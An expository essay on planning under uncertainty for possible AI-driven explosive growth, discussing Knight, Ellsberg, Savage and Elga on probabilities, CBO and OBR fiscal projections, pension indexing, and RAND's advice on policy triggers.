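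This method doesn't always identify a best option, but it shows the government that it needs to know more about costs and harm, and it encourages people to invent better options. For example, the government might spend $8 billion now and another $32 billion only if early signs of explosive growth appeared. With perfect warning and no false alarms, the expected loss would be $16 billion at 25% and $24 billion at 50%, lower than for any option in the table. If the signs came too late, the loss would be $108 billion. To keep the expected loss within the $40 billion limit at every probability in the range, the government would need timely warning of at least 53% of explosions.

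The $40 billion limit is itself a judgement. If it were $38 billion, partial preparation would have failed at the top of the original range. So a planner who distrusts probabilities and adopts this method still has to choose a number that can determine the answer.

### Knight, Ellsberg and unknown odds

The economist Frank Knight gave the classic reason for treating some probabilities differently in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people can calculate the odds, as with dice, or measure them from many similar cases, as fire insurers do, and "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that no group of similar cases exists. Explosive growth falls under uncertainty because no past economy has had human-level AI. Knight wrote that business people facing uncertainty still form estimates all the time, and also judge how far to trust them.

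Daniel Ellsberg turned the distinction into a problem for decision theory in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball than a black one. But if yellow also wins either bet, many of the same people would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow.

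No single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule explains both. The chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds, so a bet on black has a worst-case chance of winning of zero, against one-third for red. In the other pair, a bet on black or yellow has a worst-case chance of two-thirds, against one-third for red or yellow. Ellsberg tried the problem informally on colleagues, and later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. The experiments don't settle whether people who choose this way are making a mistake.

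### Does a rational person need a single probability?

Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising expected value with one set of probabilities. People who make Ellsberg's choices break one of those rules. Savage's defenders conclude that these people are irrational, while his critics conclude that the rule is too strict.

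Adam Elga tried to break the tie in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with an argument about pairs of bets. A version for explosive growth uses these two:

- the first wins $70 if explosive growth happens and loses $20 if it doesn't
- the second loses $60 if explosive growth happens and wins $30 if it doesn't

Together the two bets pay $10 whatever happens. Someone with a range of 2% to 50% who uses the worst-case rule would value the first at −$18.20 and the second at −$15, refuse each if offered it alone, and so turn down a guaranteed $10. If handed the bets one at a time, the same person would pay up to $18.20 to get rid of the first and up to $15 to get rid of the second, and so could lose $33.20 for certain. This cannot happen to someone with a single probability, because the expected values of the two bets then add up to $10 whatever that probability is, so at least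 one of them must be positive.

The usual reply is that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming can accept the first, because holding it makes the second worth taking. Elga objects to replies of this kind because he thinks a bet's merits should not depend on which earlier bets a person refused. Defenders of ranges can also point out that using a single probability rules out guaranteed losses but still allows large ones, for example when someone sticks to 25% although the evidence supports 3%.

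Looking ahead solves the problem in the example, but governments rarely know which decisions are coming or consider them together. A pensions department might plan for the slowest growth in the range while an employment department plans for the fastest. Each would be cautious, but together they could spend money on policies that cancel each other out. A shared best estimate helps prevent that. The range is still useful for checking which decisions would change if the estimate were wrong.

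### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Expected value also has a weakness, because a large enough prize can make up for any odds, however low. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks a man to hand over his wallet in exchange for an enormous reward the next day. However little the man believes him, the mugger can promise a reward big enough to give handing over the wallet a positive expected value, yet few people think the man should do it.

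A one-in-four chance of explosive growth is very different from a one-in-a-trillion chance. At 25%, a measure that costs $5 billion is worthwhile if it would prevent $20 billion of harm, so the argument for it does not depend on astronomical stakes. At one in a trillion, it would have to prevent harm worth billions of trillions of dollars, and the decision would depend on whether the chance was one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion, which nobody can judge. Even 2%, the bottom of the range, is higher than the probability of many risks that people routinely insure against.

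The same worry applies when an *action* has only a tiny chance of making a difference. Someone may reasonably think that explosive growth has a one-in-four chance of happening, but that a particular research grant has only a one-in-a-billion chance of changing how that growth turns out. If the case for the grant rests on the value of trillions of future lives, it has the same structure as the mugger's offer.

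### How official bodies plan for fast growth

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects productivity to grow slightly faster as more people use generative AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) report in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that the CBO's budget projections include an extra 0.1 percentage points a year from AI over the coming decade. They explore four scenarios in which AI adds another 0.5 or 1 point, but decline to assign them probabilities because doing so seems "exceedingly difficult".

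CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in thirty years. In Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, with 0.5 points of extra productivity growth and widely shared gains, debt reaches 136%. Most of the improvement comes from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because Social Security raises existing pensions only in line with prices. Dynan and colleagues warn that much of this saving may not happen, since Congress has usually kept most kinds of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

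Larger productivity gains could also reduce the deficit less than expected. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But if AI causes the rise, more than half of that reduction could be lost, because people might live longer and draw more benefits, and income might shift from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.

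Explosive growth is far outside all these scenarios. A single year of 30% growth would cut a debt of 175% of GDP to about 135% if the government borrowed nothing more that year. That is as much as the mildest scenario would cut it in thirty years.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, projects in the central scenario of *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that public debt will rise from about 95% of GDP in 2030–31 to about 300% in 2075–76. It cites estimates that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but its optimistic scenario adds only 0.4, based on Britain's record before the 2008 financial crisis. Its pessimistic scenario subtracts 1.2. By 2075–76, GDP is almost 17% above the central path in the optimistic scenario and about 35% below it in the pessimistic one.

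Governments can reasonably leave explosive growth out of their debt planning. If it came, existing debt would shrink relative to the economy without any preparation. A government that delayed tax rises or spending cuts on a one-in-four chance of explosive growth would be wrong three times in four, and the Office for Budget Responsibility finds that early action costs much less than late action. One argument for borrowing more now is that it would let today's taxpayers share in a richer future, but Dynan and colleagues conclude that the theory gives no clear guidance. The answer depends on how households and firms change their saving, and on how much weight society puts on sharing the gains between generations.

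The omission matters more for policies that explosive growth could overwhelm. In an interview with the news service The Center Square, Elmendorf, a former head of CBO, described the uncertainty as a reason to adopt insurance-like policies now. He would start with worker training and job placement, because they address problems the country already has. Karger and colleagues found that 72% of the economists they surveyed also supported retraining for workers affected by AI, and 37% supported a universal basic income.

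Training is useful in all four of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, in which at most 6% of workers lose their place in the workforce. It would be much less useful if AI could do nearly all the work, because people would have few jobs to train for. A policy can therefore look robust only because planners left out the scenario in which it fails. The payment system in the break-even example would do better than training in that scenario, but it would waste money if few people lost their jobs.

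### Pensions and climate damages

Pension rules can also fail when growth is fast. US Social Security ties new retirees' starting pensions to wages, then raises them only with prices. If wages then grew by 30% a year for ten years, a pension that began at 40% of the average wage would end at about 3%. It would buy as much as before, but the pensioner would be very poor by the standards of the time. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%, so pensioners would share in rising wages, but they would gain little if nearly all the new income went to owners of capital. Linking pensions to average income per person would cover both cases.

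The trustees of US Social Security and Medicare plan around a single case and revise it each year. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) raised the forecast for annual productivity growth between 2025 and 2035 by 0.05 percentage points from the previous year's forecast. In *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), the trustees call their central assumptions best estimates and promise to re-evaluate them. Annual revision works well if growth changes gradually, but it would be too slow if growth rose tenfold within a decade and a new pension law took several years to pass.

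A 25% chance of explosive growth would lower the value of preventing climate damage by at most a quarter, depending on the type of damage. Suppose a flood in 2100 will destroy $1 billion of property however rich the world is by then. The loss would matter very little to people whom explosive growth had made rich, so the value of preventing the flood would fall by up to a quarter, as with the price of a thirty-year bond. But if warming destroys a fixed share of output, the loss matters as much to rich people as to poor ones, and the value of preventing it does not fall.

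### Using forecasts to set triggers

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for scenarios instead of a single forecast. They separate policies that are useful on any timetable from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes employing staff who can evaluate AI systems and tracking what the systems can do. They also want governments to fund research and infrastructure steadily whatever the forecasts, because such projects take years and stopping and restarting them is expensive. The second group includes strict near-term safety rules and waiting to see how AI affects jobs. Governments should state which assumptions these policies depend on and decide in advance what would make them reconsider.

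They give two examples of such triggers. Planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Different policies need different evidence. Security measures should take effect when an AI system first shows a dangerous ability, even before its release, while governments can mostly wait to adjust labour policy until jobs, wages and productivity actually change. But Sarma and colleagues add that governments must build unemployment insurance and training programmes beforehand, because passing the laws and setting up the administration takes years.

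Sarma and colleagues oppose "trip wires" that would trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. People dispute what each milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

That is a good argument against fixing the response in advance, but a trigger that requires no action is easy to ignore. A compromise would be to fix the procedure. For example, a law could require the finance ministry to publish a new assessment within sixty days and release money for an emergency payment system, while leaving larger decisions to ministers. The trigger would also have to come early enough. In the payoff example, staged preparation met the standard only if the warning came in time for more than half of explosions.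 Growth figures alone might not provide warning in time that often, because much of the acceleration comes late.

### What planners lose without probabilities

Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least reliable signals available to planners, well below trends in computing power and investment. They also note that decision-makers have often ignored forecasts, partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether a particular policy would change that chance. They suggest forecasting the outcome under each policy instead.

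It would be a mistake to go further and use scenarios with no probabilities at all. In the payoff table, a planner who compared only the outcomes would find a largest regret of 70 for carrying on, 34 for partial preparation and 30 for full preparation. The planner would therefore choose full preparation, even if explosive growth had a one-in-a-million chance.

Planners who consider only "plausible" scenarios to avoid assigning probabilities are still using probabilities without stating them. Dynan and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four scenarios, the fastest of which adds one percentage point to annual productivity growth. A reader who plans only for those scenarios treats explosive growth as if its probability were zero.

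Sarma and colleagues also see the opposite danger: a planner can always point to a possible catastrophe, so the argument that being unprepared is worse than being over-prepared can justify almost any spending on safety. The break-even test limits this by requiring a cost, a loss and at least a rough probability. To approve the $5 billion payment system, officials need to agree only that the chance of explosive growth during its lifetime is above 5%, even if they disagree about whether it is 10% or 50%.
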